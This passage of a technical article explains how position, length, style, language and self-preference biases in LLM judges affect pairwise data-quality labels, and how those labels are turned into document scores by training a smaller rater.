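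The values for the two documents always sum to one, because the other terms cancel:

$$q_{ij} + q_{ji} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_{ij} + 1 - p_{ji}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_{ji} + 1 - p_{ij}) = 1.$$

Uncorrected values need not do this. In the example, the two pages' chances of winning from first place sum to 1.30.

If the two documents are identical, swapping them changes nothing, so $p_{ij} = p_{ji}$ and $q_{ij}$ is exactly 0.5, however strongly the judge favours one position.

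Whatever causes the bias, the average $q_{ij}$ is the probability that the judge would choose $i$ if a coin toss decided which document came first. But it still describes a biased judge, and a developer may want to know which document the judge would choose without the bias.

### Averaging the log-odds

Estimating that requires an assumption about how the bias works. The simplest one is the position term from the previous section, written $b$ from here on. A document with a score advantage of $d$ then has log-odds of $d + b$ in first place and $d - b$ in second, and their average is

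$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(d + b) + (d - b)\right] = d,$$

so the position term cancels exactly, whatever its size. Written with the judge's probabilities, the corrected preference is

$$r_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} - \log\frac{p_{ji}}{1-p_{ji}}\right]\right).$$

Exchanging $i$ and $j$ reverses the sign inside the brackets, and σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), so these values sum to one as well. Identical documents again get 0.5.

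Suppose $d = 2$ and $b = 3$. The document wins with probability σ(5) = 0.993 when it comes first and σ(−1) = 0.269 when it comes second. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.631. Averaging the log-odds gives (5 − 1)/2 = 2, or a probability of 0.881, which is what the same judge would output with no position bias.

### The same winner with different confidence

Both averages rank document $i$ above document $j$ exactly when $p_{ij}$ is greater than $p_{ji}$, that is, when $i$ does better from first place than $j$ does. They therefore always give the same winner and differ only in confidence, even if the assumption about $b$ is false.

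A common measure of confidence is the confidence margin, |2p − 1|, which is 0 for an undecided judge and 1 for a certain one. If the position-term assumption holds, the probability average has

$$2q_{ij} - 1 = \frac{\sinh d}{\cosh d + \cosh b},$$

where sinh x = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2 and cosh x = (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)/2. Since cosh b is 1 when b is 0 and grows as b moves away from 0 in either direction, any position bias pulls the average towards 0.5. The table shows this for a document with a score advantage of 2. The last column gives the smallest score advantage that would produce a margin of 0.5.

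| $b$ | Probability when first | Probability when second | Average | Margin | Advantage needed for a margin of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.76 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.953 | 0.731 | 0.842 | 0.68 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.741 | 0.48 | 2.07 |
| 3 | 0.993 | 0.269 | 0.631 | 0.26 | 3.01 |

Wettig and colleagues set a 75% threshold for their training pairs, which is equivalent to a margin of 0.5. With $b = 3$, they would drop the example pair if they averaged probabilities, which gives a margin of 0.26, and keep it if they averaged log-odds, which gives a margin of 0.76.

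Dropping the pair isn't necessarily a mistake. For the two probabilities to average at least 0.75, they must add up to at least 1.5, and since neither can exceed 1, both must be at least 0.5. The filter therefore removes every pair on which the judge's preference reverses when the order is swapped. This fits the aims of Wettig and colleagues, who suspected that position bias caused some of the low-confidence answers. A filter on the log-odds average would keep some of the reversed pairs, and whether it should depends on how much one trusts the assumption.

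The choice also affects the score differences the small model learns. In the example, the label of 0.631 corresponds to a score difference of 0.54, but the true difference is 2. Averaging probabilities shrinks small differences by a larger factor than large ones, whereas shrinking them all by the same factor would be harmless. With $b = 3$, true differences of 1, 4 and 6 become about 0.2, 1.9 and 3.7.

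### When the position term is not constant

Averaging log-odds cancels the position term $b$ as long as it has the same value in both orders of a pair, even if it differs between pairs. Averaging probabilities can rank pairs in the wrong order when $b$ differs between them. For example, a pair with $d = 2$ and $b = 3$ gets 0.631, while a pair with a weaker preference, $d = 1$, and $b = 0$ gets 0.731.

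Neither average can remove a position effect that changes when the documents trade places. Suppose coming first adds 3 to the log-odds of the fractions page but only 1 to those of the volcanoes page. The fractions page then has log-odds of $d + 3$ when it comes first and $d - 1$ when it comes second, which average to $d + 1$. If $d$ is 2, the developer sees 5 and 1, the same values that a score advantage of 3 and a constant position term of 2 would produce. Some $d$ and $b$ will fit any two log-odds, so a single pair can never show that the assumption of a constant position effect is wrong.

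Adding a third document allows a partial check of whether the corrected log-odds are differences between scores. If they are, A's advantage over B plus B's advantage over C should equal A's advantage over C. If the first two are 1.2 and 0.8 but the third is 3.5, the check fails, though the cause may be inconsistent preferences rather than document position. QuRating's data don't allow this check because each document appears in only one pair.

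### Probabilities close to 0 or 1

Log-odds change quickly near the ends of the probability scale. Suppose the judge gives a document a probability of 0.9999 when it comes first and 0.00001 when it comes second. The log-odds are 9.2 and −11.5, and their average converts back to a preference of 0.24. If the first probability were 0.999999 instead, the preference would be 0.76. The average of the two probabilities is within 0.0001 of 0.5 in both cases.

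Differences that small may come from rounding, and an interface that lists only the 20 most likely tokens may not show them. Extreme probabilities are also unreliable if the judge is overconfident, as the judge in Landesberg's test was. A developer can reduce the effect of these errors by limiting the probabilities to a range such as 0.01 to 0.99 before taking log-odds. With these limits, both versions of the extreme case give 0.5, and the earlier example changes only from 0.881 to 0.858.

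The problem is worse for a developer who has to count repeated answers. With 20 answers in each order and the probabilities from the earlier example, all 20 answers would favour the document in first place about 87% of the time, making the log-odds infinite. Adding half an answer to each document's count avoids this but weakens the preference. If a document is chosen in all 20 answers when placed first and in 5 of 20 when placed second, the corrected preference for it is 0.79. Averaging the shares needs no such adjustment, so it is the natural choice for a developer without access to token probabilities.

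In the most extreme case, the judge always picks the document shown first, with complete certainty. Then $p_{ij}$ and $p_{ji}$ are both 1, and the probability average is 0.5 for every pair. This is the right result because the answers contain no information about the documents. The log-odds average is undefined because it subtracts infinity from infinity.

Real judges are slightly less than certain. With $d = 2$ and $b = 10$, the document wins with probability 0.999994 from first place and 0.0003 from second. The probability average is 0.5002, which is useless as a label, while the log-odds average is still 0.881. If the assumption holds even at these extremes, the log-odds average has recovered a real preference from a judge that seemed to respond only to order; otherwise, it has turned noise into a confident label. The judge's own answers to the pair aren't enough to tell which has happened,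 but human choices on a sample of pairs could be.

### Keeping only the verdicts

A developer who sees only the judge's verdicts can still ask in both orders and count conflicting verdicts as a tie, as Shibata and Miyamura do.

Treating conflicting verdicts as a tie takes as many calls as averaging and loses more information. In the running example, the verdicts conflict, so the pair becomes a tie. If the judge always gives its more likely answer, every pair whose score difference is smaller than the position term also becomes a tie. With $b = 3$, that includes pairs in which an unbiased judge would favour one document with a probability as high as 0.95.

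Using probabilities instead of wins and losses helps most when there are few comparisons. Liusie and colleagues had five open models compare machine-written summaries of news articles, with 16 summaries per article and each pair shown in both orders. They fitted scores once from wins and losses and once from probabilities. With 48 of the 240 possible comparisons per article, using probabilities raised the rank correlation with human ratings for every model, from 0.319 to 0.332 for Mistral-7B and from 0.366 to 0.426 for FlanT5-3B, which gained the most. With all 240 comparisons, the two methods' correlations were within 0.01 of each other.

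### One random order per pair

Asking the model about each pair once, with the two documents in random order, takes half as many queries as asking in both orders. Cui and colleagues did this in *Introspective X Training*, with seven comparisons per document.

Randomising the order makes the bias equally likely to favour either document, but doesn't remove it from any individual answer. In the running example, the judge outputs 0.993 or 0.269, depending on the coin toss. Over many tosses the labels average 0.631, the same as the probability average, but each label is off by 0.36.

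These errors partly cancel over several comparisons, but seven is a small number. If the order is chosen independently at random for each comparison, about 45% of documents will appear in the same position in at least five of their seven comparisons, and about 1.6% will do so in all seven. A developer could avoid this without running extra comparisons by assigning positions so that each document comes first three or four times. Cui and colleagues also reduce their scores to five quality labels, so moderate errors matter only for documents near a boundary between labels.

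A confidence filter works badly with single answers. Suppose $d = 1$ and $b = 3$. The better document wins with probability 0.98 when it comes first, but when it comes second, the other document wins with probability 0.88. Both answers have a margin above 0.5, so the filter would accept the wrong one as well as the right one.

Whether to ask in both orders or to compare more pairs depends on what else goes wrong. Suppose the judge's log-odds contain a second error that is specific to the pair and stays the same when the documents trade places, such as a weakness for one page's tidy headings. Let $v$ be the variance of this error, and suppose that each document gets $k$ calls against opponents whose scores are known. The variance of the error in its estimated score is:

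- $2v/k$ if the judge sees $k/2$ opponents in both orders, because the position term cancels but there are fewer opponents.
- $(v + b^2)/k$ if the judge sees $k$ opponents in one random order each.
- $v/k$ if the judge sees $k$ opponents in one order each and the developer subtracts the correct $b$.

By this calculation, swapping the order works better than using a random order only when $b^2$ is larger than $v$. Subtracting the position term would work better than either, but the developer first has to find its value.

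### Estimating the bias from a single order

Liusie and colleagues estimate the position term without asking the judge about any pair twice. If a developer draws and orders texts at random, the texts placed first are on average no better than those placed second. So if the judge gives the first text an average probability well above 0.5, position must be the cause.

They add a bias parameter γ to the model and set it to

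$$\gamma = -\operatorname{logit}(\bar p) = -\log\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p},$$

where $\bar p$ is the average probability of the first text winning. The model subtracts γ from the score difference, so the advantage of coming first is $b = -\gamma$. Put differently, the formula picks the $b$ for which two equally good texts would produce the observed average, since σ(b) = $\bar p$. Llama2-7B had an average of 0.78, which makes $b$ about 1.27. For Mistral-7B the average was 0.51 and $b$ is only 0.04.

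This estimate is too small when many pairs have a clear winner, because averaging probabilities pulls the result towards 0.5. Suppose that $b$ is 3 and that the first text is better by 2 in half of the pairs and worse by 2 in the other half. The probabilities are 0.993 and 0.731, their average is 0.862, and the formula gives 1.83. Averaging the log-odds, 5 and 1, would give 3, but a few extreme probabilities could distort that average. Liusie and colleagues chose their approximation because the more direct calculation for their model becomes infinite as a probability approaches 0 or 1.

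The table shows what each method would make of the running example, with 1.83 as the estimated position term.

| Method | Calls per pair | Preference for the better document |
|---|---|---|
| Both orders, average probability | 2 | 0.631 |
| Both orders, average log-odds | 2 | 0.881 |
| Both orders, verdicts only | 2 | tie |
| One random order | 1 | 0.993 or 0.269 |
| One order, estimated position term | 1 | 0.960 or 0.697 |

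Even an estimate that is much too small helps here, because the better document now wins from either place.

In the tests by Liusie and colleagues, the correction greatly improved single-order results for Llama2-7B and made little difference for Mistral-7B. Llama2-7B was the better judge in this test despite its bias, so favouring one position is not enough reason to reject a model.

They also found that corrected single-order comparisons performed about as well as comparisons in both orders. A single order often did better with few comparisons, and both orders sometimes did slightly better with more. But the example they feature is Mistral-7B judging the coherence of stories, and that model has almost no position bias to correct, so the example mostly shows the benefit of comparing a wider variety of pairs.

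A single estimated term has to fit every pair, so this method assumes more than averaging log-odds does. Several of the judges that Brocai and Becker tested favoured the first position for school texts and the second for essays. In a mixed collection the two biases could cancel in $\bar p$, and the correction would then do nothing for either kind of text. Estimating a separate term for each kind of document would help. The method also fails if the order isn't random, for example if the longer document always comes first, because $\bar p$ then mixes the effect of position with real differences between the texts.

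The extra parameter makes fitting the scores slower, since the fast algorithm that Liusie and colleagues otherwise use no longer applies. They don't consider this a serious drawback because the calls to the judge account for most of the computation.

### What QuRating, MuRating and Edu-QuRating did

For QuRating, Wettig and colleagues used the probability average, with shares of repeated answers in place of token probabilities. The share of pairs that passed the 0.5 margin varied widely with the criterion and the kind of text. Among pairs of files from the code-sharing site GitHub, 70% passed for educational value but only 27% for writing style. Presumably GPT-3.5-turbo had little basis for choosing the more beautifully written of two code files, so its answers depended more on position and chance.

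For MuRating, Chen and colleagues also prompted GPT-4o several times with the documents in each order and averaged the preference probabilities. They applied the confidence margin too, except to training pairs made up of a text and its translation. These pairs are labeled 0.5 by design, so the margin would have removed all of them. The label extends the rule about identical documents to documents with identical content, and trains the small model to give both versions the same score.

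Garrod and colleagues recorded GPT-4.1-mini's token probabilities in the forward and reverse orders for Edu-QuRating, but their paper gives no formula for combining them. When they later had another model compare chatbot answers, they pooled the results from both orders into one win rate. This makes a simple average plausible for the document labels too, but doesn't confirm it. Anyone reusing the labels can check the rule in the project's public code.

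Two of the likely rules would have the same effect on training. Edu-QuRating trains its small model with the cross-entropy loss. For a label $y$ and a predicted probability $\hat p$, this loss is

$$-y \log \hat p - (1-y)\log(1-\hat p).$$

The loss is linear in the label, so the losses for the labels 0.993 and 0.269 add up to twice the loss for their average, 0.631. Training on the two orders as separate examples is therefore equivalent to averaging the probabilities first. Averaging the log-odds would instead give the small model a target of 0.881.

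How much the choice between averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds matters depends on the size of GPT-4.1-mini's position term for educational documents. If the term is around 0.5, a document with a score advantage of 2 gets 0.871 from averaging the probabilities and 0.881 from averaging the log-odds, so the choice hardly matters. A few hundred pairs, with the probabilities from both orders recorded, would be enough to estimate the term roughly.

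## What swapping the order cannot correct

Comparing two documents in both orders cancels a model's bias toward one position in the prompt, but not its biases about polish, length or language, because those features stay the same in either order. A model can therefore choose the wrong document both times.

### A bias inside the score

Let $v_i$ be the educational value of document $i$, $f_i$ the amount of some other feature it has, such as polish, and $w$ the weight the judge gives that feature. The judge's score for the document is then

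$$s_i = v_i + w f_i.$$

Averaging the log-odds from both orders cancels the position term $b$ and leaves

$$s_i - s_j = (v_i - v_j) + w(f_i - f_j).$$

The reward for polish is still there.

Suppose a plain page on fractions is 0.3 better than a glossy one, but the judge adds 1.8 for the glossy page's polish. Let $b$ be 0.5. The table shows the plain page's chances of winning with this judge and with one that ignores polish.

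| Judge | Plain page first | Plain page second | Average | Confidence margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ignores polish | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| rewards polish | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.61 |

The better judge gives different verdicts in the two orders, and a filter that requires a margin of 0.5 would drop the pair. The filter would keep the worse judge's wrong label because that judge gives the same verdict in both orders. A low swap inconsistency can thus result from a strong bias.

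The check with three documents fails to catch the problem too, since differences between the scores $s_i$ always add up.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026; not the 2024 paper of that name) measured such biases in five judges. Some pairs had the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple notation for headings, bullet points and bold type. In others, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but added no new facts. The table gives the share of pairs on which the judge chose the markdown or longer version, minus the share on which it chose the plain or shorter one.

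| Judge | Markdown | Longer version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

First-position bias, measured the same way on pairs of identical answers, was at most 0.04. Asking in both orders and counting conflicting verdicts as ties changed the markdown bias by no more than 0.06, as expected from the algebra. Step-by-step reasoning helped more, lowering the markdown bias from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4.

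### Rewriting web pages in Wikipedia style

The largest test of this kind on web text is in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz. They drew 100,000 texts at random from FineWeb and had Qwen 2.5 72B rewrite each in the style of a Wikipedia article. The model had to keep every fact, date and name, add nothing new, and stay within 10% of the original length. Three small classifiers then scored both versions for educational value on a scale from about 0 to 5.

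| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Lifted over the threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

In the paper's abstract, the FineWeb-Edu figure is about 7%. Even 6% is a lot for a filter that keeps only about 9% of FineWeb's tokens. With a stricter threshold of 4, the rewrite still got about 1% of the texts past the FineWeb-Edu classifier.

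The gain in score depends heavily on the page. A chatty review of a chocolate-flavoured tea went from 0.52 to 2.76 once it had a heading and referred to its writer as "a user". A blog post inviting readers to reply with a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79. But a description of a classroom activity on binary code, which already scored 4.17, fell to 4.15.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also used the FineWeb-Edu classifier to score 20,000 texts from each of 26 subject areas. The rewritten texts had a higher average in every area. In books and literature, nearly three-quarters of them scored above the median original. Scores also varied by subject before any rewriting, with science pages among the highest, so a fixed threshold keeps many texts from some subjects and almost none from others.

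The researchers acknowledge that the rewrites are imperfect. All three classifiers build on the same 110-million-parameter model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The study also had no control rewrite in another style, so some of the gain may come from the fact that a language model wrote the new text.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about pairwise judges, because these small classifiers grade one document at a time and learned to do so from large judges' grades. The classifiers could have learned a shortcut that the large judges don't use, although human raters in the same study also graded pages lower than the large judge did.

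### Length

For *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected human verdicts on 2,205 pairs of chatbot answers in seven languages and showed the same pairs to 12 judges in both orders. The judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time on average, compared with 60.2% for people.

The difference came from pairs of very unequal length. On overall quality, when one answer was at least twice as long, the judges favoured the longer answer by 9.1 percentage points more than people did. When the lengths differed by less than 25%, judges and people favoured the longer answer about equally (a gap of −0.2 points). Longer answers also tend to differ in content, so length may not be the whole cause.

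This supports the decision by Wettig and colleagues to give both excerpts the same number of tokens. Equal lengths make $f_i - f_j$ zero, so the judge's weight $w$ no longer matters. Matching lengths is safer than correcting for length afterwards, because the correction would differ between judges. In Soumik's test, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter version, while Llama 3.3 70B strongly preferred the longer one.

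Correcting for length bias can also remove a real difference in quality. When Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, all five judges correctly chose the complete version in at least 88% of cases. Comparing only equal-length excerpts can hide the fact that one full page covers its topic while the other stops halfway.

### Language

In QuRating, Wettig and colleagues told the judge in the prompt to ignore the language of the texts, but they still found a preference for English. Their small model gave English text slightly higher ratings on average and seemed to penalise non-Latin scripts, with Russian and Ukrainian among the lowest rated. However, some languages had higher median ratings than English on some criteria, and one of the highly rated GitHub files was a programming tutorial in Spanish.

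*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses translated texts, which makes it easier to separate language from content. The researchers gave seven judges multiple-choice questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, in English and 14 other languages. They told the judges to disregard language and averaged the results over both orders, except for GPT-5.1 in the mixed-language test.

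The study measured the preference for English by comparing a judge's accuracy when the right answer was in English with its accuracy when the right answer was in the other language. A judge that ignored language would do about equally well in both cases. With English questions, most judges did better when the right answer was also in English. With questions in the other language, Aya Expanse 32B still favoured English in almost every case, while M-Prometheus 14B nearly always favoured the language of the question. Web documents come without a question, but prompts about educational value are usually in English.

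Using the same language for both answers removes the language preference, but judges' accuracy still varies by language. Judges were most accurate in European languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba. The gap between English and other languages was larger in the humanities and social sciences than in mathematics and engineering. A developer who compares Yoruba pages only with each other would avoid favouring English but still get less reliable labels, especially for history lessons.

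Chen and colleagues' training pairs for MuRating, in which a text and its translation share the label 0.5, attack the preference more directly.

### Familiar text

Judges may also favour text that they can easily predict. In *Who Judges Matters*, judges favoured answers from models in their own family. They also assigned higher probabilities to those answers, with an average log-probability of −0.69 per token, against −1.38 for answers from other families (typical token probabilities of about 0.50 and 0.25). Adjusting for predictability reduced the same-family preference by 61%.

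This doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference, since clear writing may be both easier to predict and better. Predictability also doesn't seem to be the only cause. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges still favoured their own outputs among the quarter of texts most predictable to them, clearly for programming tasks but barely for health questions. For language bias, Zhou and colleagues found only a modest correlation, of about −0.3 to −0.4, between one judge's preferences and differences in perplexity. Language still explained some of the preferences after they accounted for perplexity, especially for low-resource languages such as Yoruba.

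Any bias toward text that the judge model considers probable likely has little effect on QuRating's educational scores. Wettig and colleagues compared their ratings of a million pieces of text with the probabilities that Llama-2-7B assigned to them. Only the ratings for writing style showed a clear relation, with a rank correlation of 0.50. However, the judge was GPT-3.5-turbo, which may assign high probability to different texts.

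*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) gives reason to doubt that each model favours only its own writing. If models share a preference for familiar text, adding a second judge from another company may not balance the first. The paper reanalyses an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models chose between a human-written and a machine-written description of the same product, research paper or film, with each pair shown in both orders.

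All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. A model's preference for machine-written text was 1.9 percentage points stronger when the text was its own, a difference that could be due to chance. Many of the choices depended on the order in which the texts were shown. Showing both orders pulls those results towards 50%, so the underlying preference may be stronger than these figures suggest.

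Product descriptions are written to sell, and lessons may be different. But judges also share other mistakes. When one of the five best judges tested by Mikhailov and colleagues disagreed with the human verdict, another of the five also disagreed with it 69% of the time. A majority vote of the five did no better than the best single judge.

### Topics and social groups

Wettig and colleagues noticed that their model gave high ratings to some texts that were about schools and universities but had little educational value. They call this an educational shortcut and suggest that a better prompt or a stronger judge might fix it.

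They also examined whose pages their ratings favour. For this they used AboutMe, a collection of 10 million web pages in which people and organisations describe themselves, with labels for topic, social role and region. They selected 10% of the pages in two ways, either drawing at random with better odds for higher-rated pages or taking only the top 10%. A group that the ratings neither favour nor disfavour would keep 10% of its pages. These are some of the results for educational value:

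| Pages about or by | Kept, better odds | Kept, top 10% only |
|---|---|---|
| research and universities | 16% | 38% |
| students and schools | 15% | 37% |
| health care | 14% | 30% |
| online stores | 7% | 2% |
| cars and vehicles | 7% | 1% |
| speech-language pathologists | 20% | 49% |
| hairstylists | 7% | 1% |
| bands | 6% | 1% |
| people in sub-Saharan Africa | 10% | 11% |
| people in eastern Asia | 8% | 5% |

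Much of this is what a filter for educational value should do, since a speech therapist's website is more likely to explain something than a band's. The figures don't show whether an equally informative page by a hairstylist would be rated lower, but the effect on the collection is the same either way. Across the four criteria, several conventionally female roles tended to be rated lower, including beauty therapists and people who describe themselves as "mommy".

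The selection method matters as much as the ratings. Keeping only the top 10% turned a mild bias against hairstylists into near-total removal. The differences between regions were small by comparison.

### When a reward for style is fair

Clear style is arguably part of educational value, so some of the rise from 1.19 to 1.49 may be deserved. QuRating's prompt mentions clear explanations, and FineWeb-Edu's limits a page's score for disorganisation, which a Wikipedia-style rewrite can repair.

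People reward style too. In *Content vs. Form*, Kunievsky and Pertusi (2026) studied persuasive essays by American pupils. They assumed, as in the algebra above, that a score is the sum of a content term and a style term. They had a language model rewrite each essay several times without changing its arguments, and scored the versions with models trained on human marks. Pupils from richer backgrounds scored 0.67 points higher on a scale from 1 to 6. Content accounted for about 69% of this gap, style for 26%, and differences in how the two groups' essays were scored for the rest.

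Markers here reward style, though much less than content. Whether style should count is a separate question. Kunievsky and Pertusi point out that some pupils learn the conventions of school writing at home and others don't, so markers who reward clarity fairly can end up rewarding background too.

A way to tell a fair reward from a spurious one is to compare a document with its own rewrite and put the same question to people. Let $f$ and $f'$ be the polish of the original and the rewrite, and let $u$ be the weight that people give to polish. If the content is unchanged, $v$ cancels, leaving these log-odds in favour of the rewrite:

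$$\text{judge: } w(f' - f), \qquad \text{people: } u(f' - f).$$

If $w$ and $u$ agree, the judge rewards polish about as much as the human raters do. Any excess of $w$ over $u$ is spurious by those raters' standard.

Soumik ran a small version of this test on 30 of the pairs with identical content. Two people chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. By this measure, a slight preference for markdown is fair, but those four judges mostly exceed it. Two people and 30 pairs are too few to settle how large the excess is, and the pairs were chatbot answers, not web pages.

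For educational documents, the human raters should be teachers or others who know the intended readers, and their instructions should be worded the same as the judge's. Someone also has to check that each rewrite keeps the facts. A second rewrite in a plain style would help, because without it a preference for machine-written text could be mistaken for a preference for polish.

Teachers can also overrate polish. If they and the judge both prefer a smoother version even though pupils learn no more from it, the judge's preference will look fair in the test. Detecting this would require giving the two versions to different pupils and testing what they learned.

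## Turning comparisons into document scores

To score a whole collection, developers train a smaller language model, called the rater, to reproduce the judge's preferences by scoring one document at a time. The rater also learns the judge's biases, including any tendency to score polished writing too highly.

### Why the scores come from a model

Cui and colleagues use a simpler way to turn comparisons into scores. They fit a classical Bradley–Terry model, which gives each document its own number. This works for them because each document takes part in seven comparisons.

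Fitting scores this way would not work for QuRating, which compares each document only once. Suppose the judge prefers a page on fractions to a page on volcanoes with probability 0.9. The best-fitting difference between their scores is 2.2, but neither page is compared with any other document, so their scores cannot be placed relative to the rest of the half million. The fitted scores also could not be used to score a new page.

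A rater calculates the score from the text, so pages with similar features get similar scores. This links pairs that have no document in common. Wettig and colleagues started from Sheared-Llama-1.3B, a model with 1.3 billion parameters that had already learned to predict text, and added four small output layers, one for each criterion. Edu-QuRating's main rater has six outputs.

The rater scores one text at a time, so it can pick up position bias only from the judge's labels. Its rankings also can't contain cycles.

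### One pair through the loss

Let $s_i$ and $s_j$ be the rater's scores for two texts, and let $y$ be the judge's preference probability for text $j$. The rater's own prediction is $\sigma(s_j - s_i)$, so the cross-entropy loss that training minimises becomes

$$L = -y \log \sigma(s_j - s_i) - (1-y) \log \sigma(s_i - s_j).$$

Suppose the judge prefers the page on fractions with $y = 0.9$, and the untrained rater gives it 0.8 and the page on volcanoes 0.3. The difference is 0.5, so the rater predicts σ(0.5) = 0.622. The loss is

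$$-0.9 \log 0.622 - 0.1 \log 0.378 \approx 0.427 + 0.097 = 0.524.$$

The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference is $\sigma(s_j - s_i) - y$, which is −0.28 here. Because the slope is negative, a larger difference would lower the loss, so training raises $s_j$ and lowers $s_i$. The table shows the same pair at other score differences.

| Score difference | Rater's prediction | Loss | Slope |
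|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.213 | −0.63 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | −0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.524 | −0.28 |
| 2.2 | 0.900 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.418 | +0.08 |

The loss is lowest when the prediction equals the judge's 0.9. If the prediction is higher, training pulls the two scores closer together. If the label were 1 instead of 0.9, the loss would always fall as the difference between the scores grew.

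Training changes scores by adjusting the rater's parameters, so raising the score of the fractions page also raises the scores of pages that resemble it, whether they share its clear explanations or only its tidy headings. If the judge picked the wrong page at random in a tenth of pairs, the rater would learn smaller score differences but rank pages in much the same order, but if the judge always favored tidy headings, the rater would learn to give higher scores to pages that have them.

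### Leaving out the uncertain pairs

Wettig and colleagues trained their rater only on pairs with a confidence margin of at least 50%. For educational value, that was 173,765 of the 245,657 labelled pairs.

The filter is useful when the judge's choice depends on the order of the texts. If the judge picks whichever text comes first, a lesson and a gossip column get a label of 0.5, which would train the rater to score them as equally educational. But two equally good lessons also get 0.5, and that label would correctly train the rater to give them similar scores. The filter discards both pairs because their labels are the same.

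The same margin means something different in MuRating, because Chen and colleagues combine the votes of four raters. A margin of 50% requires at least three of them to agree, and a margin of 80% requires all four.

The filter also affects the rater's measured agreement with the judge. Wettig and colleagues tested the rater on held-out pairs that had passed the filter, and it chose the same text as the judge in 93.6% of them. The test left out the 29% of pairs on which the judge was least certain, where both models are most likely to be wrong. Agreement over all pairs would be about 81% if the rater matched the judge on half of those, and about 87% if it matched on 70%.

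Close pairs matter in practice because a developer who keeps a tenth of a collection has to set a cutoff score, and many documents on either side of it have nearly the same score. A rater can be almost perfect at telling lessons from spam and still choose poorly among the documents near the cutoff.

### How closely raters match their judges

Each figure below is the share of held-out pairs on which the rater gave the higher score to the text its judge preferred.

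| Rater | Starting model | Labels from | Test pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuRating, educational value | Sheared-Llama-1.3B | GPT-3.5-turbo | margin of at least 50% | 93.6% |
| QuRating, educational value | Sheared-Llama-1.3B | GPT-3.5-turbo | margin of at least 80% | 95.9% |
| Edu-QuRating, mean of six criteria | Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | GPT-4.1-mini | 50,000 per criterion | 89.5% |
| Edu-QuRating, mean of six criteria | Gemma-3-4B | GPT-4.1-mini | 50,000 per criterion | 91.7% |
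| MuRating | BGE-M3 | four raters combined | margin of at least 50% | 90.7% |
| MuRating | BGE-M3 | four raters combined | margin of at least 80% | 93.1% |

MuRating's accuracy was 90.7% at the margin Chen and colleagues used for training. The figure they report, over 93%, holds only at the stricter margin.

These numbers aren't a fair basis for ranking the three raters. Garrod and colleagues mention no margin filter, so their test probably included close pairs that the other two left out. Their documents had also all passed an educational filter already, which makes them harder to tell apart than random web pages. MuRating's rater has to handle 18 languages. The judges also differ, and a judge with simple, predictable preferences is easier to imitate than one whose choices depend on many factors.

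The comparison within Edu-QuRating is fair, since both raters learned from the same number of pairs. The larger model did better on all six criteria.

Imitating a judge's clear preferences may not take much understanding. Wettig and colleagues also trained a rater from random initial parameters, without any earlier training on language, and it still matched the judge on 85.3% of the filtered pairs for educational value. Word choice and layout are probably enough to predict many of the judge's choices. The usual rater was less accurate on specialised text, with 88.8% agreement on GitHub code and 88.9% on arXiv papers, compared with 94.8% on ordinary web pages.

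None of the figures in the table measures agreement with people. Suppose a rater matches its judge on 92% of pairs, and the judge matches a panel of teachers on 80%. The rater could then match the teachers on as few as 72% of pairs, if it differs from the judge only where the judge agrees with the teachers, or as many as 88%, if it differs only where the judge disagrees with them. If the two kinds of disagreement were unrelated, the figure would be about 75%.

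### How many pairs a rater needs

Garrod and colleagues trained Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B on different numbers of pairs and measured the loss on held-out pairs.

| Training pairs | Lowest held-out loss |
|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.307 |
| 100,000 | 0.264 |
| 200,000 | 0.245 |
| 300,000 | 0.245 |
| 400,000 | 0.244 |

The gains level off at about 200,000 pairs, so doubling the number of judge calls beyond that would add almost nothing. QuRating's filter left about 156,000 pairs for training on educational value, not far below that level.

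The curve may have flattened because the rater was close to the lowest possible loss, or because a model of that size could learn no more. In the second case, a larger rater such as Gemma-3-4B might still benefit from more pairs. Even a perfect rater can't reach zero loss, because the labels are probabilities. The lowest possible loss was 0.325 in the worked example. For a whole dataset, it depends on how certain the judge is, and Garrod and colleagues do not report it.

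For the same reason, losses on different criteria are hard to compare. Gemma-3-4B reached a loss of 0.128 on the criteria for children's reading material and 0.175 on those for teachers' guides. The first set may be easier to learn, or the judge may have been more certain about it.

### From scores to a training set

Once every document has a score, the developer has to decide which to keep. Wettig and colleagues rescaled the ratings to a standard deviation of 1 and drew documents at random, without putting any back, with probabilities proportional to

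$$\exp\left(\frac{s_i}{\tau}\right).$$

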